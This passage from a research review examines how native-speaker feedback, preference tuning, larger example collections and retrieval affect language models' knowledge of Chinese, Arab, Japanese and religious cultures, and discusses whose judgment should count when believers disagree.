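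CARE beat the best general dataset in ten of the twelve combinations. It lost by 0.01 points for Llama on Arab culture and by 0.07 for Mistral on Chinese culture. Each cell below gives the score without tuning, with the best general dataset, and with CARE.

| Model | Chinese culture | Arab culture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 / 4.16 / 4.89 | 3.30 / 3.88 / 3.87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 / 6.38 / 6.90 | 5.33 / 5.77 / 5.85 |
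| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.29 / 7.55 / 7.61 | 4.62 / 4.88 / 5.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 / 3.69 / 3.61 | 2.11 / 2.22 / 2.39 |

On Arab culture, general data produced all of Llama's gain, more than four fifths of Gemma's and more than half of Qwen's, so much of what these models learned from CARE was probably not about Arab culture. Cultural data mattered more for Chinese, where general data gave Llama only a third of its gain and made Gemma slightly worse.

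The comparison slightly disadvantages CARE, because the table shows the best result from two or three general datasets, and the Arabic ones had about three times as many pairs as CARE. Guo and colleagues write that the general datasets were 3 to 17 times larger, which is true for Arabic and for the Japanese version of OpenOrca. But the Chinese versions of OpenOrca and UltraFeedback were only slightly larger than CARE's Chinese set, and HelpSteer3 was smaller than CARE in both Chinese and Japanese.

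Native speakers' ratings usually improved the models more than an automated alternative did, but a model could get part of the benefit without human ratings. The alternative, MAPO, scores a model's own answers with the help of a translation model. DPO on the native speakers' ratings did better than MAPO in nine of the twelve combinations. MAPO did better for Llama on Arab culture (4.11 against 3.87) and Japanese culture (3.29 against 3.11), and very slightly better for Qwen on Chinese culture.

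Prompting sometimes worked as well as training. When the researchers told the untuned Qwen that it was a Chinese person familiar with Chinese culture and traditions, its score on Chinese culture rose from 7.29 to 7.94, above the tuned model's 7.61. But the same kind of prompt lowered Gemma's score on Arab culture from 5.33 to 4.07, so prompting is not a dependable substitute for training.

### Foreign examples and written answers

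More than half of CARE's Chinese training questions are about other countries. To see whether these help, Guo and colleagues trained Llama on pairs about the home culture, on pairs about foreign cultures, and on an equal mix. Each training set had 675 pairs in Chinese or 547 in Arabic. The mix gave the best results on the home culture.

How much native-speaker feedback helped is unclear. Guo and colleagues report that scores rose from 4.69 to 4.87 for Chinese culture and from 2.98 to 3.50 for Arab culture, but they attribute these gains to native pairs in one passage and to mixing in another. If the lower figures belong to the version trained only on foreign pairs, then those pairs alone raised Llama's score on Chinese culture from 3.78 to 4.69, and most of its improvement would have come from practice at answering in Chinese. On Arab culture, training on foreign pairs alone would have lowered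 its score from 3.30 to 2.98.

Supervised fine-tuning on CARE's reference answers did much worse than preference tuning. It raised five of the twelve scores, none by more than 0.14 points, and lowered the other seven. Qwen's score fell from 7.29 to 5.40 on Chinese culture, and Gemma's fell from 5.09 to 3.49 on Japanese culture.

This result is disappointing because fine-tuning on written answers is the more direct way to teach facts. The content of the answers probably didn't cause the damage, since fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, did similar harm. All four models had already been through post-training, and training them to imitate around a thousand new answers may have undone some of it. The experiment shows that this training recipe failed, but it doesn't show that native speakers' written answers are useless.

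### Results on other tests

A model could do better on CARE's own test because it has learned what CARE's graders like. Guo and colleagues therefore tried the tuned models on BLEnD's short-answer questions about everyday life and on INCLUDE's multiple-choice exam questions. Most models improved on most of these tests, which suggests that the gains are not confined to one dataset. (BLEnD has no Japanese questions, so only INCLUDE tested that language.)

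The exception was the Arabic part of INCLUDE, where tuning didn't help. Arabic had the fewest training pairs, 644, for a region of more than 20 countries. The small number of pairs may matter more than the type of question. Exam questions tend to ask for facts, and CARE helped least with factual questions on its own test, but the Chinese and Japanese exam questions ask for facts too.

Tuning Llama on native speakers' preferences barely changed its scores on tests of general knowledge. It still scored about 69% on MMLU in English, and its scores on similar tests in Chinese and Arabic changed by no more than 0.3 points.

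### Japanese text did more than Japanese feedback

The most informative comparison used the Swallow models, versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral that other researchers had trained further on Japanese text. Guo and colleagues tested each model on Japanese culture before and after this training, and with and without CARE.

| Model | Original | With CARE | With Japanese training | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
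| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.63 | 3.11 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.09 | 5.28 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.34 | 2.35 | 3.41 | 3.81 |

Japanese training raised Llama's score by 3.06 points, and feedback then added another 0.32. Feedback alone added 0.48 points. The gain from Japanese training was more than six times the gain from feedback alone for Llama, and more than seven times for Gemma.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of further pretraining, because the Swallow models had also received instruction tuning in Japanese. Collecting the feedback also took much less work. The Japanese part of CARE has 757 training questions, which a handful of people prepared and rated, whereas further pretraining requires a large collection of text and far more computing. Feedback could be good value for a developer with a small budget, even though it achieves much less.

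Mistral's results are the best evidence for the claim that feedback needs to build on what a model has already learned. Training on CARE's feedback raised the original model's score by 0.01 points, but raised it by 0.40 after the Japanese training. But Llama and Gemma both gained slightly less from feedback after the Japanese training than before it.

Llama's scores followed a similar pattern on questions about the Japanese language, including its proverbs and slang. Feedback alone lowered its score from 1.97 to 1.67. Japanese training raised it to 4.63, and feedback then raised it to 5.40, a larger gain than in any other category. The ratings seem to have helped the model use proverbs once it had learned them from Japanese text.

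With both kinds of training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored slightly higher than the original Llama 3.3 70B (6.01 against 5.82). It still scored far below the best large models of 2024, such as GPT-4o (8.27) and DeepSeek-V3 (8.45), on the same questions.

Training a model on a region's language doesn't always teach it the culture. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compared older models with versions that developers had fine-tuned for Indian users. On questions about India, Llama 2 7B scored 57%, while two fine-tuned versions scored 45% and 52%. A fine-tuned version of Gemma 7B scored higher than the original on India (53% versus 50%) but lower on the United States (74% versus 82%). The test had only 46 questions about India, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Even so, the contrast with Japan suggests that the content of the training text matters, as well as its language and quantity.

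### A retest in Arabic

*Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, published in October 2026, is an independent check on CARE. The researchers tuned models on CARE's Arabic pairs, on 31,060 pairs from their own dataset, ArabPref, and on both together. They then tested how well the models recognised appropriate behavior in each of 22 Arab countries, using 992 multiple-choice questions in each language. Two of the wrong options usually described what people do in other Arab countries, so general knowledge of the region was not enough to identify the right answer.

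| Model and training | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untuned | 63.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CARE | 67.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ArabPref | 67.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, both | 68.6% | 58.7% |
| Jais 7B, untuned | 49.6% | 39.4% |
| Jais 7B, CARE | 51.0% | 45.6% |
| Jais 7B, ArabPref | 52.6% | 40.2% |
| Jais 7B, both | 53.7% | 43.1% |

All the tuned models in the table were trained with DPO. CARE's Arabic pairs improved Qwen's answers in English by about four points but did not improve its answers in Arabic. If the pairs had taught Qwen facts about Arab life, its Arabic answers would probably have improved too. The pairs may instead have taught it something more general about how to choose an answer.

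Jais, a model built for Arabic, gained 6.2 points in Arabic after training on CARE, from a starting score of 39.4%. But elsewhere the paper reports an untuned score of 49.2% in Arabic for a Jais model of the same size. If that is the right starting point, the gain disappears.

GPT-4o also graded free-text answers out of 5, and training on CARE raised the average Arabic scores of Llama, Qwen and Jais by 0.13 to 0.17 points. Adding ArabPref raised them further. With both datasets, the best training method raised Llama's score from 3.15 to 3.69, Qwen's from 3.98 to 4.47 and Jais's from 3.54 to 4.43. ArabPref's test prompts came from the same process as its training prompts, which probably contributed to these gains.

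No method worked best for every model. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers gave Jais its highest Arabic score but made Qwen's Arabic much less fluent. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026), which tested Arabic, Chinese and Japanese data, similarly found that the properties that made fine-tuning data useful differed between languages and between model families.

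No native speakers wrote or checked the ArabPref training pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both the training and test pairs, drawing on travel blogs, embassy advice and an existing collection of cultural descriptions. People from the countries concerned reviewed the test pairs, but only automatic filters screened the training pairs. The reviewers rejected 15% of the English test pairs, including 112 of the 144 about Somalia. If the training pairs have similar faults, most of what the models learned about Somalia was wrong or out of place.

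### Fewer harmful answers, but not from native speakers' ratings

The most dramatic result comes from *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024), which reports that preference tuning cut a Mistral model's share of harmful answers from 71.96% to 3.07%. However, the two figures come from different tests.

The general test has 814 questions on sensitive subjects that could apply to any culture, with the name of a culture added. The culture-specific test has 348 questions about sensitive points in particular cultures. The starting figure of 71.96% comes from the culture-specific test and the final 3.07% from the general one, so the table compares results only within the same test. Each cell shows the share of harmful answers before tuning, after DPO, and after ORPO, a method that trains a model on the better answer while penalizing the worse one.

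| Model | General questions | Culture-specific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17.7% / 14.7% / 3.1% | 72.0% / 38.7% / 2.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36.1% / 11.6% / 1.2% | 35.0% / 14.1% / 2.2% |
| Phi 4B | 9.3% / 32.6% / 3.1% | 35.6% / 56.4% / 2.4% |

In the correct comparison, Mistral's rate of harmful answers to culture-specific questions fell from 72.0% to 2.4%, an even better result than the headline figure. But the result depended heavily on the training method. After DPO, Mistral still gave harmful answers to more than a third of those questions, and Phi did much worse on both tests than before.

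Language models supplied almost all of the feedback, although the abstract credits "feedback from diverse annotators". The researchers told two Llama models to write safe answers and Mistral 7B to write harmful ones. In most of the pairs they describe, the preferred answer came from one of the Llama models, chosen at random, and the rejected answer came from Mistral. In the others, both answers were safe and GPT-4 chose the better one. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) gives the same account of the Llama-Mistral pairs.

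Seven undergraduates per culture checked whether the test questions concerned cultural harm. GPT-4 and a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-2, judged the models' answers, and four AI safety experts settled the cases where the two disagreed. Llama-Guard-2 had also checked the training answers, so the tuned models learned from examples that one of their judges had approved.

A model can also pass the test without knowing anything about the Arab world. Many of the questions are hostile, such as one asking how the presence of immigrants devalues Arab labor markets, and a model can pass by politely declining to answer. Banerjee and colleagues found no increase in needless refusals on a general test, but that test didn't focus on questions about culture. Their result is good evidence that preference tuning can stop small models from insulting people, but not evidence about native speakers' ratings.

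### Larger collections of examples

Supervised fine-tuning on CARE may have failed partly because the dataset is small. *NativQA* (Hasan, Hasanain and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger collection, MultiNativQA, with about 64,000 question-answer pairs in seven languages.

Native speakers first wrote questions that a resident of a particular city might type into a search engine, on 18 topics including religion. A language model wrote variations of these questions, and the researchers entered all of them into Google. They collected the questions under "People also ask", along with Google's answers. Annotators then removed bad questions and corrected wrong or incomplete answers, using only the web page that Google had cited.

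Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on this collection improved its answers in Assamese and Nepali, which have little text online, and in Arabic. It helped less in Hindi. This fits the idea that people's contributions help most where a model has had the least data to learn from.

The main weakness is the scoring. Hasan and colleagues used measures such as BLEU, which compares an answer's wording with that of a reference. A model trained on edited search results learns to write like them, so its score can rise even if its facts don't improve. The annotators were also limited to correcting answers from the cited page. They couldn't add what they knew themselves, so the collection would miss customs that nobody has written down.

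For *CultureBank* (2024), researchers collected descriptions of customs from online communities and fine-tuned models on 9,402 of them. The tuned models did better on new descriptions and on two other tests of cultural awareness.

Sahu and colleagues tried to get a similar benefit without collecting new data. They translated part of a general fine-tuning dataset into 66 languages, had a language model label the results, and kept the 474,800 items with cultural content, about 15% of the total. Then they fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a model with 3.35 billion parameters, on those items alone.

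In a separate experiment, they kept the whole dataset and labelled the questions and answers by type of cultural content, place, subject and task. They removed many of the labels at random so that the model would learn to infer them. This experiment started from the version of Tiny Aya that had only been pretrained, and compared fine-tuning with and without the labels. The table shows the change in percentage points in each experiment.

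| Test | Fine-tuning on cultural items only | Adding markers to all items |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms (NormAd) | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| Everyday knowledge (BLEnD) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| General knowledge (Global MMLU) | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| Math (MGSM) | −5.0 | 0.0 |

Fine-tuning on the cultural items barely changed the cultural scores and made the model worse at math. Adding markers to the data worked much better on norms and bias, but neither approach improved everyday knowledge. Markers add no facts about food or festivals, so they can only help a model make better use of what the data already contains.

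The two columns have different starting points, so they don't show that marking a finished model would beat fine-tuning it. After training with markers, the model scored 47.3% on the bias test, still well below the finished Tiny Aya Global's 67.0%. It scored higher than Tiny Aya Global on social norms, 73.4% to 70.8%.

A language model assigned the labels, and people checked only a sample of them. Sahu and colleagues suggest that collecting cultural material deliberately may work better than filtering general data for it. The improvements from *CultureBank* and MultiNativQA are consistent with that, although the three projects used different models and tests.

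### Newer models and religious questions

None of this shows how much feedback would help the leading models. On the ArabPref test, GPT-5.4 got 79.2% of the questions right in English and 75.9% in Arabic without any cultural tuning, while the best tuned model got 68.6% and 58.7%. Even an untuned Qwen3 32B, which is much smaller than the leading models, got 73.9% and 71.4%. A large recent model is generally a better choice than a small tuned one.

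Feedback might still help a large model with its remaining mistakes, but the existing trials are little evidence either way. A good part of the improvement in small models seems to come from general lessons about writing good answers, and a model that already makes few mistakes has less to gain from those. Any other improvement would have to come from the cultural content of the feedback.

There is even less evidence on religion. ArabPref's category for religion and rituals covers conduct rather than doctrine, such as removing shoes in mosques, dress at funerals and how non-Muslims should behave during Ramadan. The main results combine this category with 15 others. Banerjee and colleagues also included religion among their twelve topics. Tuning Llama 2 with ORPO reduced harmful answers on every topic, but this does not necessarily mean that the model learned anything about the religions involved.

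*CulFiT* (2025) comes closest to testing religious knowledge. It trained models on critiques written by language models, again without native speakers, then asked them 150 questions from subjects such as world religions and sociology. On translations into 14 languages, the tuned Llama 3.1 got 62.5% right, up from 52.0%, and the tuned Qwen2.5 got 67.9%, up from 63.9%. On the English originals, both models improved by half a point or less. The training probably made the models better at handling the other languages, since learning new facts about religion should have improved their English answers too.

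A direct trial would not be hard to design. Scholars from each of the four Sunni schools could rate answers to questions like those in FiqhQA, and researchers could then train a model on the ratings and test it on rulings it had not seen. If it improved only on rulings from its training, scholars would in effect have to teach it each ruling separately. But if it became more likely to ask which school the user follows, a few hundred ratings could improve its answers to thousands of questions.

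## Whose judgment should count when believers or communities disagree?

CARE's raters agreed closely with one another, but Guo and colleagues had left out the most divisive questions, such as the one about the niqab. The researchers cite the agreement as evidence that their approach allows objective, repeatable evaluation. That conclusion is reasonable for questions about stinky tofu, but the agreement gives little idea of how the same people would have rated answers about the niqab.

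On disputed questions, developers have to decide whose ratings to use. They still face this decision if they pool everyone's ratings, because tuning can make a model give the majority's answer almost every time, even when the majority is modest.

### Native speakers, believers, scholars and the public

People who share a language don't necessarily share a religion. Millions of native Arabic speakers are Christians, and most Muslims grew up speaking a language other than Arabic. Guo and colleagues chose annotators who knew the language and the culture. That knowledge qualifies them to judge an answer about table manners, but not necessarily one about religious fasting.

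At least four groups could claim the right to judge an answer about religion. Native speakers know how the people around them talk and behave. Adherents practice the religion, trained scholars have studied its texts and rules, and the general public has opinions that surveys can measure.

Suppose a married Catholic woman in Italy asks a chatbot whether she may take the contraceptive pill. The four groups might well prefer different answers.

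| Judge | Answer this judge might prefer |
|---|---|
| An Italian speaker who isn't religious | Couples in Italy take it without a second thought |
| A practicing Catholic who uses the pill | It is a matter for the couple's conscience |
| A Catholic moral theologian | The Church forbids it as birth control but allows it as treatment for an illness |
| Most of the general public | It is a medical matter, so ask a doctor |

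These judges are answering different questions. If the woman wants to know what the Church officially teaches, the theologian is the right judge and a poll of Catholics is irrelevant. If she wants to know how Catholic couples live with the teaching, the couples know more than the theologian. If she is asking what she ought to do, no group has an obvious claim to decide, and even practicing Catholics will disagree.

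According to The Christian Post, OpenAI's researchers wrote that deciding religious truth belongs to "individuals, religious leaders, and congregations". Those three could easily disagree. CEFE-AI, the consortium behind the studies of conversion and omission, likewise describes itself as "not an arbiter of a 'single truth'". But anyone who chooses raters or writes reference answers for a disputed question has some influence over which answer a model treats as correct.

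Relying on scholars narrows the choice without ending it, since the four Sunni schools have trained scholars who disagree.

### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

Suppose many people compare two answers to a disputed question, and 60% prefer answer A while 40% prefer answer B. Preference tuning usually assumes that the probability of preferring A is σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers and σ is the function in the DPO loss. The difference in rewards that fits the ratings is:

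r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

The ideal tuned model multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp[(r_A − r_B)/β]. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, as in the CARE experiments, the new odds are:

exp(0.405/0.1) = (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58

At odds of 58 to 1, the model gives answer A about 98% of the time. The next table shows the result for other majorities and values of β.

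| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 52% | 51% |
| 55% | 88% | 60% | 55% |
| 60% | 98% | 69% | 60% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 84% | 70% |

A view that 40% of the raters hold would therefore appear in fewer than 2% of answers. If β were 1, the model would match the raters exactly, but tuning would also have a weaker effect on everything else, including plain errors.

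This amplification is useful when a question has one right answer. If only 60% of raters spot an invented verse, the tuned model will still avoid it 98% of the time. But the method can't distinguish a mistaken minority from one that belongs to another school of law.

The 98% figure assumes that the model has only two possible answers and starts out giving them equally often. It also assumes that developers pool the ratings without recording who gave them, that training continues until the model fits the ratings as well as it can, and that the chatbot picks its answers according to the model's probabilities. Real training usually stops before reaching that best fit, which would leave the minority with a larger share. The starting odds also matter. If the model had given A only 10% of the time before tuning, tuning would raise that to 86%.

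The problem can be worse when only one person rates each question. The data then show 100% support for that person's answer, whatever the community thinks. No finite difference in rewards fits 100% perfectly, so the model keeps moving toward that answer until training stops.

### Disagreement between and within countries

The PRISM ratings, which came from people born in 75 countries, show how much a model's rank can depend on who rates it. Kirk and colleagues used them to rank 21 models, all from 2023 or earlier. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because the order of the top ten also varied a lot between random groups of 100 people.

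People within a country also disagreed. When Americans saw the most popular model's answer alongside answers from three other randomly chosen models, they rated it highest at most 45% of the time. Differences also persisted when people asked the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked "Does God exist?" in nearly identical words.

Kirk and colleagues also ran simulations in which a group of 100 Americans chose one model for everybody. All-white groups chose models that suited the population as a whole at least as well as those chosen by representative groups, but non-white people were worse off with the all-white groups' choices than with the representative groups' choices. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have had no reason to prefer a representative group.

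The participants also disagreed about how important it is for a model to reflect their values. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated this at 54 on average, and the ratings varied much more than those for factual, fluent and helpful answers, which averaged 86 to 89.

PRISM is a poor test of whether people would prefer answers that describe several views, because the researchers told the models to write no more than 50 words.

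In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about situations in which a personal preference conflicts with a local norm. In a typical situation, a guest can wait for an Indian host to start eating or start while the food is hot. Each person said what they would do and what society would consider appropriate.

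People agreed least when the situation was set in their own country. Borah and colleagues point to earlier research in which people noticed more variety in their own group and understood outsiders through simpler rules. For example, five foreigners might all answer that guests in India wait for the host, while five Indians might think of different exceptions. High agreement can therefore mean that none of the raters knows the place well. CARE's raters did know the cultures, so this doesn't undermine its results, but it makes agreement a doubtful way to choose raters.

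The same person could also answer the two questions differently. Brazilians and Indians gave themselves more freedom to ignore a norm than they thought society would allow, while Americans and South Africans gave themselves slightly less. The gaps were modest, but rater instructions should still specify whether to judge by personal taste or local expectations.

### Raters can't choose an answer they never see

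A much larger study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 60 everyday requests, participants chose among four answers. Usually, two of the answers reflected opposing sets of values and a third balanced them. The fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

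Most of the questions concerned two contrasts from research on values around the world. One is between traditional, often religious, values and secular ones, and the other is between valuing economic and physical security and valuing individual self-expression. In every country, preferences clustered around the balanced answers, but many people clearly leaned toward each side.

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values. They matched only 41% of people's preferences, even counting everyone who leaned further that way than the models did. But the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer. If people chose it because they liked it, the models suit more people than the 41% figure suggests.

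This uniformity limits what a model can learn from feedback. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If people are shown only secular answers, their ratings can show which one they like best but not that some of them wanted a religious answer.

When the researchers asked a model for four answers separately, at least one of the four reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When they asked for four answers at once "that represent diverse values", this rose to 60%. The models could evidently write such answers but rarely did so by default.

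The researchers also tested whether tuning could make Llama models favor a particular set of values, using PRISM's questions and GPT-4o in place of raters who held those values. Models tuned on ordinary sets of answers reflected the chosen values little better than the originals did, but those tuned on deliberately varied sets won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged those comparisons, so the result shows what the models could learn from the ratings, not whether people would prefer the tuned models.

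If a panel of religious scholars is rating answers that all follow the Hanafi ruling, a Maliki scholar can mark them down but can't reward the Maliki ruling. Developers could ask the model for one answer per school, or let the scholars write their own answers.

Zhang and colleagues then collected 233,319 comparisons of varied answers from 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 questions, whereas PRISM had one rater per question. A developer needs several raters per question to see that people split 60 to 40 on it.

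### Several views, one tradition or the whole spread

A model does not have to adopt the majority's answer when people disagree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three goals: presenting the range of views people hold, answering faithfully from a specified perspective, and matching how common each answer is in a population.

Presenting several views is the safest course when the model knows nothing about the user. It also describes the dispute accurately and can help a user who hasn't chosen a side. But a survey of opinion may not help a man who needs to know tonight whether to say a funeral prayer. Somebody also has to decide which views to include. If a model gives a tiny faction the same space as a position that most scholars hold, readers may think the two are equally common, but leaving the faction out keeps its view from being heard.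 Wu and Bodhwani add that variety alone proves little, because a model can produce many different answers that nobody in the community holds.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) proposes that a model discussing disputed values should make clear when a view is only one of several reasonable ones, point out when the user's view conflicts with others, and change its position only for good reasons. For example, if a user insists that all Muslims reject the funeral prayer for someone buried abroad, the model should revise its account when he produces evidence, but not because he repeats himself or gets annoyed.

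Answering within a tradition that the user names is more useful for practical religious questions. A Hanafi who asks for the Hanafi ruling gets an answer he can act on, and scholars of that school can check it. But users have to know their tradition and be willing to name it. A convert may not know which school her mosque follows, and a member of a persecuted minority may have good reason not to tell a chatbot. Guessing from a user's name or language would be worse, since a person called Muhammad might be Sunni, Shia or not religious at all.

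Models may also fall back on stereotypes when told who someone is. Borah and colleagues told six small models to assume a person's country, age and gender, then compared how often models and people put personal preference before the norm. With these details, one DeepSeek model's average error rose from 0.09 to 0.13, while OLMo 2 7B's fell from 0.28 to 0.22. The test covered customs, not religious law, but it is a reason to check answers for a named tradition with people who belong to it.

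Matching the spread of opinion is the right goal for a model that simulates a survey, but a poor one for a model that gives advice. If 40% of people hold a view, 40% of the answers reflect it, which sounds fairest to minorities. But a person who asked the same question several times would get contradictory rulings, and the model would recommend some rulings more often only because they are more popular.

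It would also give fewer people an answer that fits their own tradition. Suppose 60% of users belong to one school and 40% to another, and each user wants their own school's ruling.

| What the model does | Majority users served | Minority users served | All users served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the majority's ruling 98% of the time | 98% | 2% | 60% |
| Picks a ruling at random to match the 60/40 split | 60% | 40% | 52% |
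| Learns the user's school and answers correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A developer who tracks only average satisfaction would choose the model that nearly ignores the minority, because it does better on average than the one that matches the spread of views. The last row is an ideal, but it shows why asking "Which school do you follow?" is better than either alternative for a question of religious law.

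A model can also match the overall distribution of answers while getting every group wrong. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses option A 80% of the time, and another group of the same size chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps these rates still matches the population's overall rate of 50%. Checking each group separately would reveal the error, but this requires enough people in every group.

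The models that Borah and colleagues tested often chose the same option as most people, but they were poor at identifying which situations people disagreed about. The best correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini, though larger models may do better.

Developers can use the same ratings to teach a model about more than one tradition if they record which tradition each rater belongs to. A question that splits a mixed panel 60 to 40 may get near-unanimous ratings once it specifies "for a Hanafi" or "for a Shafi'i". Tuning then amplifies each school's own answer. This works less well for disputes within a single community, such as whether a custom is outdated, because the two sides have no names that a user could give.

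### Chatbots for a single faith

Some believers have built their own chatbots instead of waiting for general ones to improve. Raza Merchant founded hyder.ai, which draws on Shia sources, history and scholarship. He told Brown that general chatbots had information about Islam but often "lacked the religious context needed to answer a Shia Muslim accurately". Shia Muslims are roughly 10% to 15% of all Muslims, so the majority could outweigh them in pooled ratings.

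Hyder.ai is also meant to separate established sources from matters on which scholars legitimately disagree, and to identify whose position it is giving instead of "presenting one opinion as universally binding". Merchant was describing a goal, not test results. The goal is sensible even within one branch of Islam, since many Shia Muslims follow the rulings of a senior living jurist, and those jurists differ on some points.

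In the same article, the sociologist Christopher Helland raised a harder problem. In Brown's paraphrase, he asked whether a group that trains a model to represent its religion also shapes how users understand that religion. It surely does, because someone has to choose the sources and decide which disagreements are legitimate. A faith-specific chatbot could leave out reformers and small sects, just as a general one can leave out the whole religion. Helland also expects a chatbot's influence to grow as people keep using it and come to trust it, even if it never claims to be clergy.

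Still, a chatbot that openly represents one faith has an advantage over a general chatbot that follows one school without mentioning it, because users know roughly which perspective they are getting. A parish priest also selects what to teach, and his parishioners know who appointed him. Users could judge the chatbot better if the company named the scholars who chose its sources and settled disputed points.

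The same question arises for companies that sell religious safeguards. *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* quotes Nick Skytland of Gloo, a firm whose software restricts and monitors chatbots to keep them "theologically aligned". Someone must first decide which theology to align the chatbot with. The article also describes religious groups trying to influence AI companies directly. This could bring believers' concerns into general models, but it would favor religions with money and organized leaders.

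Tejeda y Moreno objected that OpenAI's report on religious requests gave no figures for modern Pagans. The omission would matter if a company used such figures to recruit raters. If it recruited 1,000 raters in proportion to the requests, 450 would cover Islam, 10 would cover Buddhism, and 140 would cover all the religions the report doesn't list, including modern Paganism. Even ten raters are too few to measure a group's opinion, since the margin of error on an even split would be about 31 points.

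A minimum number of raters for each religion would help, but it would not settle who speaks for Pagans, who belong to many independent traditions with no common scripture or central authority. A panel of practitioners from several of those traditions would probably be the best available judge, and their disagreements would be worth recording along with their ratings.

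## What can other remedies do that feedback cannot?

A model that never learned a ruling can still state it correctly if software finds the text and gives it to the model. Ratings rarely supply missing knowledge like this, because they mostly help a model choose among answers it can already give. Training on text from a region can also add facts, and other methods can make a model sound more natural or block offensive answers. But none of these remedies can settle a question on which believers disagree.

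### Looking up the source

Retrieval means looking up passages in a set of sources and giving them to the model before it answers. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, published in January 2026, measures how much this helps. Its test, IslamicFaithQA, has 3,810 short questions in Arabic and English, each with a single reference answer. About a quarter concern inheritance law. The researchers drew the questions from existing Islamic tests, and when a test labeled its questions by difficulty, they kept only the hardest. GPT-4.1 rewrote the questions and also marked the answers.

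Simple retrieval has four steps:

1. In advance, a small language model turns each of the Qur'an's 6,236 verses into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a question arrives, in Arabic or English, the same model turns it into numbers too.
3. The software picks the five verses whose numbers are closest to the question's.
4. The chatbot reads the question and the five verses, then answers.

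The paper's other method lets the chatbot choose what to look up. It can search the whole Qur'an or one chapter, get information about a chapter, and read a particular verse. If a search finds nothing useful, it can keep searching with different words.

One question was when the time for Fajr, the dawn prayer, begins. After simple retrieval, Qwen3 4B answered that it begins at dawn, which it defined as sunrise. The time for Fajr ends at sunrise, so a believer who followed this answer would miss the prayer. With repeated searching, the same model correctly answered "true dawn", when the first light becomes distinct from the night, and cited Quran 2:187.

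The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the two languages.

| Model | Without retrieval | Simple retrieval | Repeated searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.65% | 51.50% | 57.30% |
| Qwen3 4B | 30.83% | 38.85% | 48.90% |
| Fanar-1-9B | 38.18% | 41.20% | Not reported |
| ALLaM 7B | 39.55% | 40.76% | Not reported |

The researchers had already trained the three smaller models on 25,000 example answers about Islam and then on scores from a model judge. Qwen3 4B started at 21.85%. Training on the examples added 8.7 points, and training on the judge's scores added 0.3. Simple retrieval then added 8 points, and repeated searching added another 10. But for ALLaM, the judge's scores and simple retrieval each added little more than a point. The judge was a language model, so training on its scores is only loosely comparable to training on native-speaker feedback.

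With repeated searching, Qwen3 4B matched the performance of Fanar-2-27B, a model nearly seven times its size, answering from memory. But Qwen3 4B made six searches or look-ups per question on average and took 3.45 seconds instead of 0.52.

### Why retrieval still fails

Even the best system failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly. The paper doesn't report how many of these it answered wrongly and how many it left unanswered. It does describe 36 questions that the model answered correctly only with repeated searching. After simple retrieval, it had declined 24 and answered 12 wrongly. But a gain of several percentage points on 3,810 questions means hundreds of extra correct answers, so these 36 can only be a small sample. The count also leaves out any questions that the model answered correctly after simple retrieval but not after repeated searching.

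One likely reason for the remaining errors is that the collection contained only the Qur'an, while much of Islamic law and nearly all the details of Muhammad's life come from other sources. The search also missed many relevant verses. On a separate test it scored 0.138, where 1 would mean that it always put the relevant verses first. A keyword search scored 0.094. Even with the right verse, the model still has to divide the estate correctly to answer an inheritance question.

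Some of the errors are debatable. One question asks for the main objective of training oneself to love doing good. AceGPT, an Arabic model, answered that it builds character, earns rewards and benefits society. The judge marked this wrong because the reference answer was true happiness.

The test was also meant to avoid disputed questions, but GPT-4.1's instructions for writing questions include a sample that asks whether Muslims must wash again before prayer after eating camel meat. The sample answer, based on a hadith, is yes. That is the Hanbali ruling, and the other three Sunni schools generally disagree. Since the sample is disputed, the test may well include disputed questions too. Retrieval would not resolve them, because a system that finds one school's source will answer with that school's ruling.

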